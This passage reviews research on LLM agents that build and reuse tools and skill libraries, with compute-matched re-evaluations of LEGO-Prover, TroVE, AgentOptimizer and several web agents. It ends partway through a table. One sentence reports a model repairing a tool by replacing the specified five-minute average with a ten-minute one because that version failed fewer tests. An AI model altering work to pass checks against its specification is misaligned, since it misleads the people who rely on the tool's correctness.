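*Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a comparison that LATM lacked, between an agent that writes new code each time and one that uses tools made in advance. The agent diagnoses alarms at the dock where packages leave an Amazon warehouse. It follows a written procedure with 44 decision points, such as whether a robot's error rate is too high. The ordinary version writes and runs new code at each decision point it reaches. For the other version, GLM-4.7, a large open model, wrote a tool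 for each decision point in advance, and a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, called these tools.

The tools still helped, mostly by cutting output from 14,998 to 6,225 tokens per alarm and median response time by 42%. On 1,500 past alarms, the error rate also fell from 2.8% to 1.8%. With a different small model, GLM-4.5-Air, it fell from 1.7% to 0.8%. The agent that wrote fresh code had sometimes chosen a similar but wrong measurement, or found the right answer and then reported it incorrectly. A fixed tool avoids these errors because it does the same thing every time.

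The improvement came from the tools rather than from differences in training. The researchers had trained the agents separately for work with and without tools, but when they switched off the tools for the Qwen agent trained to use them, its accuracy was 96.9%, about the same as the 97.2% of the agent trained without them.

Making the whole library took about 800,000 tokens, and using it saved 8,773 tokens per alarm, so it would break even after about 91 alarms. This is only a rough estimate, because GLM-4.7's tokens probably cost more than Qwen's and the figure leaves out the work of the people who specified the test answers and reviewed the tools. But even if each token used to make the tools cost ten times as much as each token saved, the library would have broken even after roughly 900 alarms, and Amazon had already used it on more than 5,000.

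Current models are also better at repairing their tools than GPT-4 was in the LATM experiments. Given a trace of real queries, GLM-4.7 wrote tools that passed every held-out case 84.9% of the time, and 94.5% when it could also revise them after failed tests. The smaller GLM-4.7 Flash reached only 65.8% with the same help. Repair could also make a tool worse. In one case, the model replaced the five-minute average that the written procedure called for with a ten-minute average, because the new version failed fewer tests.

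Tools also need maintenance. One data source switched from percentages to decimals without notice, so 75 became 0.75. Kujanpää and colleagues correct such problems by running the tool-making process again, so part of M recurs.

The savings can be much larger when a batch contains millions of items. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave ten current models three such batches and a budget of 5 million tokens, far too few to answer every item separately. The agents could write a program, train a small model to do the work, or combine methods. On one task, extracting details from 4.77 million product listings, Claude Opus 5 built a solution for about $31, while answering every item directly would have cost an estimated $27,914. The solution scored 0.461 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.483 for direct answers. At those prices, it broke even after about 5,400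 items, not counting GPU time.

In 48 of the 60 runs, the agent's solution scored clearly below the same model's direct answers, so being able to solve a problem did not mean that a model could build a good tool for it. On the product task, Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 0.444 to 0.154 after it handed the whole batch to a small ready-made model without training it for the job. In eight runs, the agent ran out of tokens before delivering a complete set of answers. A simple script with the same token budget, which trained a small model on answers from GLM 5.3 Flash, often did better than the agents.

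An agent that handles requests one at a time also doesn't know in advance how often a problem will come up. *AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) gave models a stream of 60 problems from eight families and let them make only three tools. Three of the families accounted for about 85% of the problems, so it was best to wait until a family came up a second time before making a tool for it.

Four models from Anthropic and OpenAI mostly followed this strategy in a version with coloured balls. Only 4% to 28% of their choices were colours they were seeing for the first time. But when they had to write scripts for maths problems, 88% to 100% of their tools were for a family of problems they were seeing for the first time. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share was 4% with balls and 99% with scripts. Training an open model on the ball game made it wait in that game, but not before writing scripts. LATM avoids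 this problem because its scaffold collects several examples of a new task before the tool maker writes any code.

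## Re-tests at equal cost and counts of actual reuse

Amazon's warehouse agent reused its tools because it followed the same written procedure for every alarm. Competition maths is much less repetitive, but three systems from 2023 and 2024 seemed to show that a library helps there too. LEGO-Prover stores small mathematical proofs, while TroVE and AgentOptimizer store Python functions. All three scored higher than the simpler systems their creators compared them with.

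An agent that maintains a skill library can score higher even if the library doesn't help, because it usually makes more calls to its base model, and each extra call is another chance to find the right answer. Between 2024 and 2026, Ian Berlot-Attwell of the University of Toronto and several colleagues therefore counted how often a stored skill appeared in a second solution, and compared the library systems with simpler ones on about the same budget.

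### What the three systems do

*LEGO-Prover* (2023) describes a system that translates proofs from ordinary English into Isabelle, a formal language whose software checks every step. The system's prover breaks a proof into steps and suggests lemmas, which are smaller results that would help. It then retrieves similar lemmas from the library and writes the formal proof. Meanwhile, the evolver proves the suggested lemmas and rewrites old ones, for example by replacing specific numbers with variables. A new lemma enters the library if Isabelle accepts it and it isn't nearly identical to an existing one. This check is much stricter than Voyager's, where another model judged the result.

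LEGO-Prover used GPT-3.5 and was allowed 100 attempts at each problem in miniF2F, a set of 488 problems from high-school competitions. It solved 50.0% of the test half, compared with 45.5% for the best earlier system, and its library grew to more than 22,000 lemmas. On the other half, with 50 attempts per problem, removing both the library and the evolver reduced the success rate from 50.4% to 47.1%. The gap widened as the library grew, but this may not show that skills were accumulating, because the reduced version also did much less computation.

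*TroVE* (Wang, Neubig and Fried, 2024) answers maths and table questions by writing Python programs. For each question, the model writes 15 programs. Five use only ordinary Python, five are meant to call functions from the library, and five define a new function. TroVE picks a program that gives the most common answer and, if that program defined a new function, adds the function to the library. It periodically deletes rarely used functions. With CodeLlama 7B, a small open model, TroVE solved 11% of the intermediate algebra problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, while direct prompting solved 5%. On TabMWP, a set of word problems about tables, TroVE scored 47% and direct prompting 43%. These figures come from the best of five runs.

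*Offline Training of Language Model Agents with Functions as Learnable Weights* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested AgentOptimizer, which builds its library before the test. An agent attempted 20 practice maths problems. GPT-4 then read the record of those attempts and added, revised or deleted functions, and the scaffold undid any change that lowered the practice score. On 80 new precalculus problems, the finished library raised the score from 53.8% to 62.5%, or from 43 correct answers to 50. The researchers also tried a larger practice set, drawing small batches from 100 intermediate algebra problems instead of using the same 20 each time. Only one of four batch sizes improved the score, and only slightly.

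### How often a stored skill was used again

*Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) counted a lemma as reused only if it appeared in at least two solutions, since a lemma can help with one proof and never be useful again. In the published logs of LEGO-Prover's successful proofs, the model had seen 1,233 lemmas, about 6% of those it had learned. Only one appeared word for word in two proofs. A looser count, by name alone, found six lemmas in two proofs and none in three.

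A rerun of TroVE on 3,201 MATH problems ended with 15 functions, not counting lines that import Python packages. Correct answers reused only two of them, `is_prime` twice and `is_perfect_square` once.

These counts would miss a lemma that the model adapts instead of copying. LEGO-Prover's creators had inspected 135 solved problems and judged that retrieved lemmas helped with 24% of them. In about half of those cases, the model had used the old lemma as a guide for writing a new one. To look for this kind of reuse across problems, Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026), in *Is This LLM Library Learning?*, measured how much of a lemma's text appears in a proof:

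soft use = |LCS(L, P)| / |L|

L is the lemma and P is the proof. LCS is their longest common subsequence, the longest series of words and symbols that appears in both in the same order, possibly with other text in between. The vertical bars mean length. If a lemma has 50 words and symbols and 48 of them appear in the same order in the proof, the score is 48/50 = 0.96.

One lemma that scored 0.96 gives a formula for the product (2 + 3)(2² + 3²)(2⁴ + 3⁴)… with any number of factors. It's almost the entire solution to a contest problem that asks for the product of the first seven factors, and few other problems would need it. Low and middling scores mean less, because formal proofs share a lot of standard wording. For the same problem, the scaffold retrieved a lemma stating that k¹² = (k⁶)², which scored about 0.7 even though the proof used neither the lemma's result nor its method.

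Finally, the researchers converted lemmas and proofs into embeddings, the lists of numbers Voyager uses for retrieval, and checked whether any lemma was close in meaning to two proofs.

They ran LEGO-Prover with five newer models. The table counts the lemmas in the prompts of successful attempts, summed over three runs.

| Base model | Lemmas shown to the model | Named in at least one proof | Named in two or more proofs |
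|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 75 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 83 | 54 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 121 | 9 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 721 | 231 | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 583 | 47 | 1 |

Of 1,583 lemmas, 346 appeared by name in at least one proof, but only four appeared in more than one. Only one lemma was copied word for word into two proofs, the useful general rule that a^(mn) = (a^m)^n. The only lemma whose name appeared in three or more proofs restates the definition of a function as 5x + 4.

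The looser measures gave similar results. As the researchers required more text overlap, the share of solved problems that reused a lemma fell to zero, while 30% to 40% still used one. Each lemma also tended to be much closer in meaning to one proof than to any other. Both patterns also appeared in the original GPT-3.5 logs, so the change of models doesn't explain them.

TroVE reused its functions far more on tables than on MATH. Over three TabMWP runs with Llama 3.1, correct programs called `sum_column` 2,326 times and `rate_of_change` 2,230 times. But most of its functions were trivial. Of three that the researchers picked at random, one only does integer division, and another, `is_cube`, is wrong because it checks whether x³ equals x.

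AgentOptimizer also reused its tools. In one precalculus run with GPT-4o, 12 of the 53 correct answers used `evaluate_math_expressions` and nine used `solve_math_problem`. This count is looser than the one for lemmas, because it includes any tool from practice that helped with even one test problem. Many of the tools were thin wrappers around SymPy, a Python package for algebra. The agent without a library could also run Python, so it could write the same few lines when needed.

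### LEGO-Prover on a smaller budget

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues compared LEGO-Prover with Draft, Sketch, and Prove (DSP), a simpler system that turns an English proof into Isabelle code without a library. The LEGO-Prover paper had matched the two by number of attempts, which left out the computation used by the evolver. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues instead matched them by spending on tokens for commercial models and by total tokens for open ones. They found that LEGO-Prover used roughly 6 to 14 times as much computation per attempt, so they cut its number of attempts until the totals were about equal.

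| Base model | LEGO-Prover, full run | DSP | LEGO-Prover at about DSP's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.3% ($125.40) | 23.1% ($22.90) | 23.8% ($22.60) |
| o3-mini | 27.8% ($218.00) | 19.4% ($16.50) | 15.3% ($17.40) |
| Qwen3 14B | 30.6% (109.0M tokens) | 20.8% (7.0M) | 15.3% (6.5M) |
| GPT-4o mini | 25.8% ($69.90) | 35.9% ($12.10) | 17.5% ($11.90) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.0% (242.9M tokens) | 8.2% (40.5M) | 15.7% (38.9M) |

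With GPT-4o, LEGO-Prover's lead over DSP fell from 6.2 points to 0.7. To save money, the researchers used a fifth of the test set for this model, so 0.7 points is about a third of one problem. For o3-mini and Qwen3 they used a tenth, and LEGO-Prover trailed by about one problem. These samples are too small to show that DSP is better, but they provide no evidence that the library helps at this budget.

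The GPT-4o mini result is harder to interpret. LEGO-Prover did worse than DSP even in its full run, and far worse than the 50% that the original LEGO-Prover paper reported with GPT-3.5. The researchers tried five paraphrases of the prompts on a small sample and found no improvement. LEGO-Prover worked badly with this model for unknown reasons, so the comparison is weak evidence about libraries in general.

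Stopping LEGO-Prover early could put it at a disadvantage because its library has less time to grow, so the researchers also ran DSP until it had spent about as much as a full LEGO-Prover run. DSP usually did about as well as LEGO-Prover or better, although the researchers couldn't afford to match the budgets with o3-mini.

Llama 3.1 was the exception. With more computation, DSP closed over half the gap, but LEGO-Prover stayed ahead. LEGO-Prover was then run without sharing lemmas between problems, to test whether the library was responsible for its lead. The evolver still proved and revised lemmas for each problem, at the same cost. If reuse had produced the lead, the score should have dropped, but it was 30.9% ± 1.3 without sharing and 29.0% ± 2.1 with it.

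This test is much more informative than the original because it removes only reuse and leaves the extra computation in place. It also covers any reuse inside the evolver, which wouldn't show up in a count based on finished proofs. The researchers suspect that Llama 3.1 is better at refining proofs than at writing correct ones straight away, but they didn't test this.

### TroVE against 15 direct attempts

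TroVE's budget is easier to match because it always makes 15 calls per question. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) gave direct prompting 15 calls as well. Direct prompting then scored 24% on MATH, double the 12% in the original comparison. TroVE's published code, rerun for the paper, scored 22%.

They also found that TroVE's code picked a winner within each of three sets of five programs before holding a final vote, rather than holding a single vote over all 15. This could eliminate the most common answer. Suppose each set gives the right answer twice and the same wrong answer three times, but the wrong answer differs from set to set. The right answer would win a single vote, with six votes to three for each wrong one, but in TroVE's code it would lose in every set and never reach the final vote. Fixing this raised TroVE to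 25%, one point above direct prompting, but the difference was not significant over five runs.

Better voting would help both methods much more than a library would. At least one of the 15 programs was right on 44% of problems with TroVE and 43% with direct prompting, but the vote often selected a wrong answer. Of TroVE's three prompts, the one that used the library added the least. It alone found the right answer on 4% of problems, compared with 8% for the prompt that asked for a new function and 6% for the one that asked for ordinary Python.

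Berlot-Attwell and colleagues later extended the comparison to Llama 3.1 and three sets of questions about tables. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when each method gets 15 calls and TroVE's voting is corrected.

| Task | CodeLlama 7B, TroVE | CodeLlama 7B, direct | Llama 3.1 8B, TroVE | Llama 3.1 8B, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 29.1 | 26.7 | 36.3 | 40.1 |
| Counting | 26.9 | 23.6 | 28.9 | 30.9 |
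| Geometry | 7.7 | 8.4 | 14.1 | 16.3 |
| Intermediate algebra | 12.9 | 13.6 | 19.8 | 22.5 |
| Number theory | 29.6 | 28.0 | 38.2 | 40.1 |
| Prealgebra | 32.3 | 32.8 | 40.8 | 49.0 |
| Precalculus | 20.4 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 19.2 |
| TabMWP tables | 40.1 | 45.4 | 57.2 | 64.1 |
| WTQ tables | 14.7 | 18.7 | 14.3 | 19.4 |
| HiTab tables | 16.2 | 17.1 | 22.3 | 23.5 |

TroVE's clearest win was a five-point lead on precalculus with CodeLlama. Reused functions can't explain that lead or its lead on algebra, because the correct answers in both subjects reused none. On TabMWP, where TroVE reused its functions thousands of times, it lost with both models, and direct prompting with only five calls still beat it.

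Something else about TroVE must have helped on precalculus, possibly its mix of prompts. Sesterhenn and colleagues found that 15 TroVE programs gave an average of 4.8 different answers to a precalculus question, while 15 direct attempts gave 3.4, the largest difference in any subject. TroVE's library also stores lines that import Python packages, and the counts of reused functions left these lines out.

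### AgentOptimizer had no gain to correct

AgentOptimizer's advantage disappeared when the researchers repeated the original experiment with newer models, so they didn't have to match costs. The table gives average scores and total costs over three runs.

| Base model and subject | With learned tools | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, geometry | 64.2% ($11.22) | 66.3% ($1.28) |
| GPT-4o, precalculus | 61.7% ($10.94) | 63.3% ($1.87) |
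| GPT-4o mini, geometry | 60.0% ($0.77) | 60.0% ($0.09) |
| GPT-4o mini, precalculus | 58.8% ($0.81) | 58.8% ($0.15) |

Most of the extra cost came from building the library. On geometry with GPT-4o, this took $9.70 of the $11.22. The remaining $1.52 paid for 80 test problems, or 1.9 cents each, compared with 1.6 cents each without tools. In the break-even formula given earlier, u is larger than d, so the library would never pay for itself. The tool descriptions lengthen every prompt, and the tools didn't save enough work to offset this.

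This doesn't prove that the original gain was a mistake. GPT-4o replaced a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had retired, and it may have needed the tools less. The researchers also had to draw new problems because the original selection wasn't public, and in a test of 80 problems, a few more right or wrong answers visibly change the score.

### Hidden computation and its limits as an explanation

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues conclude that much or all of the apparent benefit of these libraries may come from extra computation that the original comparisons didn't count. This would explain why LEGO-Prover's lead widened as its library grew, since the evolver used more computation with every round of attempts.

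Berlot-Attwell and colleagues offer the same explanation for DynaSaur, an agent that writes Python functions as it works and keeps them for later. The DynaSaur paper reported record results on GAIA, the set of assistant-style problems, but also found that the agent seldom reused its functions. It gave every agent 20 steps without adjusting for how much computation a step used. Extra computation could account for both findings, but Berlot-Attwell and colleagues didn't rerun DynaSaur, so this remains a guess. They make a similar criticism of the Voyager paper, which counted rounds of code revision rather than computation.

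Their claims have become more careful over time. In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, a preprint about LEGO-Prover alone, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) wrote that the system's improvement vanished once they accounted for cost. The 2026 paper includes the Llama 3.1 exception, so it says only that the three systems don't consistently beat simpler ones. It also stresses that its results don't prove library learning, the practice of building reusable skills from some tasks to solve others, is impossible. It argues that extra computation can create "a convincing illusion of library learning", which researchers need to rule out before they credit a library.

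The choice of tasks probably matters most. In 2024, after looking through MATH by hand, the researchers suspected that its problems are too varied for new functions to help much, and that standard Python packages already cover what they have in common. Repeated operations alone don't make reuse worthwhile, however. Many TabMWP questions needed the same operations, and TroVE still lost. Its functions were so simple that reusing them saved the model very little.

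Another limitation is the choice of models. CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B are small, and GPT-4o and o3-mini are well behind current systems. A stronger model might write more general tools, but it would also solve more problems without them. On Pokémon Emerald, the strongest model gained the most, though from edits to its whole scaffold rather than from a library alone. The newer web-agent tests described earlier also found little advantage at equal cost, so the problem isn't confined to maths or older systems.

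Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suggest building an artificial test set from a known library of functions to distinguish a poor library from a poor choice of tasks. Researchers would then know which skills the problems share and could check whether an agent finds and reuses them.

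## Agents that learn over a sequence of tasks

Competition maths may contain too little for an agent to reuse. Websites should offer more, because most tasks on a shopping site involve the same search box, menus and order pages. An agent that works through a long list of these tasks therefore has good reason to save its routines. Researchers can also track its success rate from task to task to see whether it keeps improving, as well as whether it does better in the end.

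### How Agent Workflow Memory saves a routine

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes AWM, the web agent that stores written workflows. After a task, the scaffold sends the base model a record of the request, what each page showed and what the agent did there. It prompts the model to extract routines that are likely to come up again.

Suppose the request was to buy dry cat food on Amazon. Few later tasks will repeat that, but many will include a product search, so the model should save only the search. It also replaces "dry cat food" with the variable `{product-name}`. The finished workflow has a one-line description and a list of steps. Each step describes the state of the page, the reason for the next action, and the action itself, such as a click. The workflow is then included in the agent's prompt for later tasks on that site.

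The offline version of AWM extracts all its workflows from solved examples before the test and doesn't change them afterward. The online version has only the test tasks. It attempts them one at a time, a model judges each attempt, and the scaffold turns the apparent successes into workflows for later tasks.

A workflow can become part of a larger one. On a map site, the agent first saved "find a place by its name". A later task asked for a place's zip code, so the agent followed the saved steps to find the place and worked out the remaining steps. It saved the whole sequence as "get the zip code of a place". Wang and colleagues call this a "snowball effect". It is a clear case of building a new skill from an old one, but we can't tell from it whether the agent would have failed, or even taken much longer, without the first workflow.

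### Results on WebArena and Mind2Web

WebArena has 812 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. A program checks whether the agent completed each task. With GPT-4 and online learning, AWM completed 35.5%. Wang and colleagues mainly compare this with 23.5% for BrowserGym, an agent without workflows, a gain of 12 points, or 51% in relative terms. But BrowserGym also received each page's HTML code, while AWM saw only a simplified outline of the page. With the same outline, BrowserGym completed 15.0%, so AWM more than doubled the success rate, a gain of 20.5 points. AWM also averaged 5.9 steps per task, compared with 7.9. The two agents didn't use equal amounts of computation, since AWM makes extra model calls to judge attempts and write workflows.

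Some of the gain may come from near-duplicate tasks, because many WebArena tasks use the same templates with different details filled in. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a second test with one task from each template, 197 in all. AWM completed 33.2% of these and BrowserGym 20.5%, a gain of 12.7 points, compared with 20.5 points in the first test. AWM also had fewer tasks to learn from in the second test, which could account for part of the drop.

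Replacing specifics with variables made little difference on WebArena, where a few worked examples were apparently as useful as more general routines. Wang and colleagues also tried a simple rule that removed duplicate attempts and invalid actions but kept the rest unchanged. With this rule, the agent completed 35.6% of tasks, almost the same as before, though it averaged 6.3 steps instead of 5.9.

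Mind2Web uses recorded tasks from real websites and compares each of an agent's steps with the recorded one. The table gives the percentage of correct steps, with the percentage of tasks with every step correct in brackets. All the agents used GPT-4, and MindAct has no workflows.

| Test tasks | MindAct | AWM offline | AWM online | AWM with both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks on familiar sites | 36.2 (2.0) | 45.1 (4.8) | 43.6 (4.0) | 44.5 (1.6) |
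| Unfamiliar sites | 30.1 (2.0) | 33.7 (2.3) | 33.9 (1.6) | 33.3 (1.1) |
| Unfamiliar kinds of site | 18.6 (1.0) | 32.6 (0.7) | 35.5 (1.7) | 34.1 (1.5) |

Offline AWM raised the share of correct steps on familiar sites by 8.9 points, a relative gain of 25%. It rarely got a whole task right, since one wrong step counts as failure. On unfamiliar sites, the share of completely correct tasks hardly changed.

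It is hard to tell how much of the gain in the last row comes from transfer. The offline version used workflows picked at random from all kinds of site and still beat MindAct by 14 points. Workflows from unrelated sites would have to be surprisingly useful to explain the whole gap. AWM also presents tasks to the model in a different format from MindAct, which may account for some of it. The online version doesn't depend on transfer, because it learns new workflows on the unfamiliar site during the test.

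Using the offline and online workflows together never beat using the better set alone. Wang and colleagues suspect that the offline workflows made it harder for the agent to write and use new ones. If so, the agent's existing workflows hindered further learning, whereas compounding would require them to help it.

### A curve that flattens after about 40 tasks

On WebArena's map site, AWM's success rate rose over roughly the first 40 tasks and then leveled off. Wang and colleagues think the agent learned the most essential workflows early. Its library stayed small, averaging 7.4 workflows on WebArena, and the agent used them on 94% of test tasks.

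The curve shows a cumulative average, which is the success rate on all tasks so far. Let A(k) be the average after k tasks, and let s be 1 if the agent succeeds on the next task and 0 if it fails. The average then changes by

A(k + 1) − A(k) = (s − A(k))/(k + 1)

This average lags behind the agent's real progress. If an agent succeeded on 20% of its first 20 tasks and 50% of all later ones, its cumulative average would be 20% after 20 tasks, 35% after 40, 42.5% after 80 and 45% after 120. The line would still be rising 100 tasks after the agent stopped improving. AWM's line went flat after about 40 tasks, so the agent had probably stopped improving well before then, unless the later tasks were harder.

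The early rise is less certain because, by the same formula, the fifth result can move the average by as much as 20 points, while the hundredth can move it by only one. A few hard tasks at the start, followed by easier ones, would produce a rising curve even if the agent learned nothing. Running the tasks in several random orders would help separate learning from luck. The flat part could hide a small improvement late in the run, but it fits the levelling-off case of the growth rule given earlier, not accelerating growth. The library may not be the cause, since a map site offers only so many operations to learn.

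The agent's self-judgement could also limit its progress. Suppose it solves 35% of its tasks, and the judge accepts 80% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones. Out of every 100 attempts, the judge would accept 28 correct ones and 13 wrong ones, so 32% of the accepted attempts would be wrong. That share would be 59% if the agent solved only 15% of tasks, and 20% if it solved 50%. In principle, a better agent would therefore collect better workflows and improve further, while a weak agent might fill its library with workflows from failed attempts. Wang and colleagues found that online AWM sometimes learned from incorrect attempts on Mind2Web, and they say this can lower its performance.

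### Web skills as code

Skills stored as code can be checked more strictly, by running them. In Agent Skill Induction (ASI), a follow-up by three of AWM's four creators, the agent stores Python functions and tests them on the website. *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the agent had to search a shop's reviews for the word "satisfied" and report the answer, which was 2. After the agent succeeded, the model wrote two functions, `open_marketing_reviews` and `search_reviews`, and rewrote its record of the task so that the record called them.

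To test the new functions, ASI deletes everything in that record after the last function call, runs the functions on the site and has the agent finish the task from there. It deletes these steps because the last one sends the answer "2", so in a full rerun the agent would seem to succeed even if both functions were broken. ASI then applies the three checks described earlier, for success, use of the new skill and a visible effect on the site. New functions passed 15.6% of the time, while AWM, which had no such test, added workflows 31.4% of the time.

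Testing skills seems to have mattered more than making them callable as code. On the shopping site, the agent completed 32.6% of tasks with untested written workflows, 39.0% when ASI tested its functions and then converted them into text, and 40.1% when the agent could call the functions directly. The step from tested text to callable code therefore added only 1.1 points. The step from untested to tested text added more, but the size of that gain is uncertain because the paper's main results list AWM at 34.8% on the same site.

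*SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) gathers skills before it receives any real tasks. A model looks at a website and proposes something to practise, such as identifying a pill from its colour and imprint. The agent tries it, and another model call judges the result. If the attempt succeeds, SkillWeaver turns it into a Python function, then generates test inputs and debugs the function. It spends 160 rounds on each site, either practising new skills or testing old ones.

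The table compares the three systems on WebArena.

| Skills and base model | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWM, GPT-4 | 15.0% | 35.5% | 20.5 | 137% |
| AWM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.7% | 36.3% | 3.6 | 11% |
| ASI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.7% | 40.4% | 7.7 | 24% |
| SkillWeaver, GPT-4o | 22.6% | 29.8% | 7.2 | 32% |
| SkillWeaver skills from GPT-4o, used by GPT-4o mini | 9.2% | 14.1% | 4.9 | 53% |

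The scaffolds differ, so the table isn't a ranking. In the two AWM rows, workflows added 20.5 points with GPT-4 but only 3.6 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the final scores were nearly the same. Claude may already have been able to do much of what GPT-4 needed the workflows for. If so, a gain measured with one model could mostly disappear with the next.

GPT-4o mini benefited from skills that a stronger model wrote, as GPT-3.5 did in the LATM experiments. It started from a very low base, so its relative gain was larger than GPT-4o's even though its absolute gain was smaller. Neither model used the skills reliably. GPT-4o failed to call `search_recipes_by_cuisine_type` when it had to save a hamburger recipe. In another task, it chose the right skill but searched for "chocolate chip, -nuts", which returned nothing.

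Functions are most useful when a task repeats the same operations. Wang and colleagues gave their agents longer requests, such as adding five products to a shopping cart, and counted how many parts they completed. On the shopping site, ASI completed all the parts in an average of 16.3 steps. AWM completed 68.3% in 21.5 steps, and the agent without skills completed 41.7% in 23.5. In one task, ASI changed both a billing and a shipping address in four steps. AWM needed 27, and the agent without skills reached the 50-step limit without finishing. Because of this limit, saving steps also raised the success rate.

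Skills also transferred to live websites, though the tests were small. Wang and colleagues took skills learned on WebArena and tested them on Target, Reddit and Google Maps, with ten requests for each site.

| Agent | Target | Reddit | Google Maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 80.0% | 40.0% | 63.3% |
| AWM | 80.0% | 56.7% | 100.0% |
| ASI | 90.0% | 76.7% | 93.3% |
| ASI, with further learning on the new site | 90.0% | 76.7% | 93.3% |

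A product-search function worked on Target, but a sorting function didn't, because it was written for a drop-down menu and Target uses a sidebar. The agent usually noticed such mismatches and avoided the outdated functions. ASI had a higher success rate than AWM, but the difference was not statistically significant. Further learning on the new sites saved ASI a few steps but didn't raise its success rate.

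Workflows stored as text can be more flexible than callable actions when a page changes halfway through a task. The AWM paper also turned workflows into callable actions, and one for booking flights failed when the site offered a choice of airports after the agent typed "New York", because the fixed sequence of steps didn't let the agent look at the new options. The agent used these callable workflows in only 18.5% of tasks.

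SkillWeaver began to combine its functions after several rounds. One function filters search results by calling a second function to close a pop-up and two more to narrow the search. Zheng and colleagues call this emergent behaviour, but they didn't measure whether the older functions helped SkillWeaver acquire new ones faster.

SAGE, another system from 2025, builds a library of Python functions and, according to Li, checks them using rewards from the environment. It also uses reinforcement learning to train the model to use the library, so its gains, like SCAFFOLD's, don't come from the library alone. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to test the trained model without the library and the original model with it.

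### Frequent use without matching benefit

*SkillFlow* is fairly close to the artificial test set that Berlot-Attwell and colleagues proposed. Its 166 office tasks form 20 families of eight or nine, and the tasks in a family share a workflow even when their subjects differ, so an agent that writes a good skill for one task should be able to use it on the next.

The agent starts each family of tasks with an empty library and works from easy tasks to hard ones. After every task, it receives its own record, and the program that checks the answer reports what was missing or wrong. The agent may then add, rewrite or delete skills. It gets more help than it would under AWM, because it doesn't have to judge its own work. The table compares 11 models with and without this process, ordered by how often they used a stored skill.

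| Model | Success without skills | Success with skills | Change in points | Tasks using a stored skill | Skills per family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 52.4% | 46.4% | −6.0 | 84.9% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.1% | 36.7% | +3.6 | 81.3% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.4% | 55.4% | +6.0 | 72.9% | 2.55 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.4% | 56.0% | +0.6 | 66.9% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 24.7% | 24.1% | −0.6 | 66.9% | 5.2 |
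| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58.4% | 60.8% | +2.4 | 60.8% | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.6% | 56.6% | 0.0 | 53.0% | 2.55 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 37.3% | 36.7% | −0.6 | 51.2% | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.7% | 71.1% | +8.4 | 45.8% | 1.05 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 28.3% | 34.9% | +6.6 | 32.5% | 2.5 |
| Qwen-Coder-Next | 45.2% | 44.6% | −0.6 | 12.0% | 5.45 |

Models that used their skills more did not gain more. The correlation between use and gain is about −0.2, which is too weak to mean much with 11 models. The first task in each family has no skills available, so an agent can use them on at most 146 tasks. In the most striking case, GPT-5.3 Codex used them on 141 and solved ten fewer tasks than it had without them. The average gain across all the models was 1.8 points. Four models each gained or lost only one task, which is effectively no change.

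Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, solving 118 tasks instead of 104. It usually kept one skill per task family and repaired it after failures. When it received the full history of earlier tasks in place of skills, it solved only 51.0% of tasks, so having more material in its prompt doesn't explain the gain.

Most models could write skills, but many couldn't fix bad ones. A mistake in an early skill often spread to later tasks in the same family. The two Qwen models tended to add a new skill after nearly every task, so their skills overlapped and their results didn't improve. Codex kept its library compact and still did worse, so keeping a library small isn't enough to improve results.

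Another problem is that setting up a memory system can change an agent's performance before it learns anything. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) measures the effect of the initial scaffold separately from the effect of later changes to it, using SkillFlow tasks. With GPT-OSS-20B, the initial scaffold added 5.2 points and the later changes added another 10.2. With the three other models, the later changes added between 0 and 2 points, and none of those gains was statistically clear.

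As in ContinualSkillBench, the tasks in SkillFlow get harder over the sequence, which makes it hard to turn the results into a learning curve. Giving the agent the same tests after every update to its library would track growth better.

### Testing the same skill set after every update

In *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey*, Feng, Wang and Sun (2026) tested SkillPivot, a system that improves an existing set of written skills. They divided questions from ToolQA, a benchmark that requires agents to look things up with tools, into six groups of 238. SkillPivot updated the skills using the agent's failures on one group at a time. After each update, the researchers tested the agent on all six groups.

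SkillPivot looks for the point where a failed attempt went wrong, and gives each step the score

V = 0.4E + 0.3P + 0.3D

SkillPivot scores each of the agent's steps on whether the tool call worked (E), whether its result came closer to the correct answer than any earlier result (P), and whether the action differed from earlier ones (D). It picks the lowest-scoring step, provided that later scores also stay low, and a much larger teacher model takes over from there. If the teacher succeeds, SkillPivot compares its steps with the agent's failed ones and makes a small edit to the skill, such as adding an instruction to try another date format when a search returns nothing. Another model call reviews the edit before it enters the skill set.

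The first three columns of the table follow the published averages. The last two split the gain over the original skills between groups whose failures had already been used for the updates and groups whose failures hadn't.

| Updates so far | Average success | Change from previous stage | Gain on groups already used | Gain on groups not yet used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.18% | – | – | – |
| 1 | 54.72% | +1.54 | +3.5 | +1.2 |
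| 2 | 55.32% | +0.60 | +2.4 | +2.0 |
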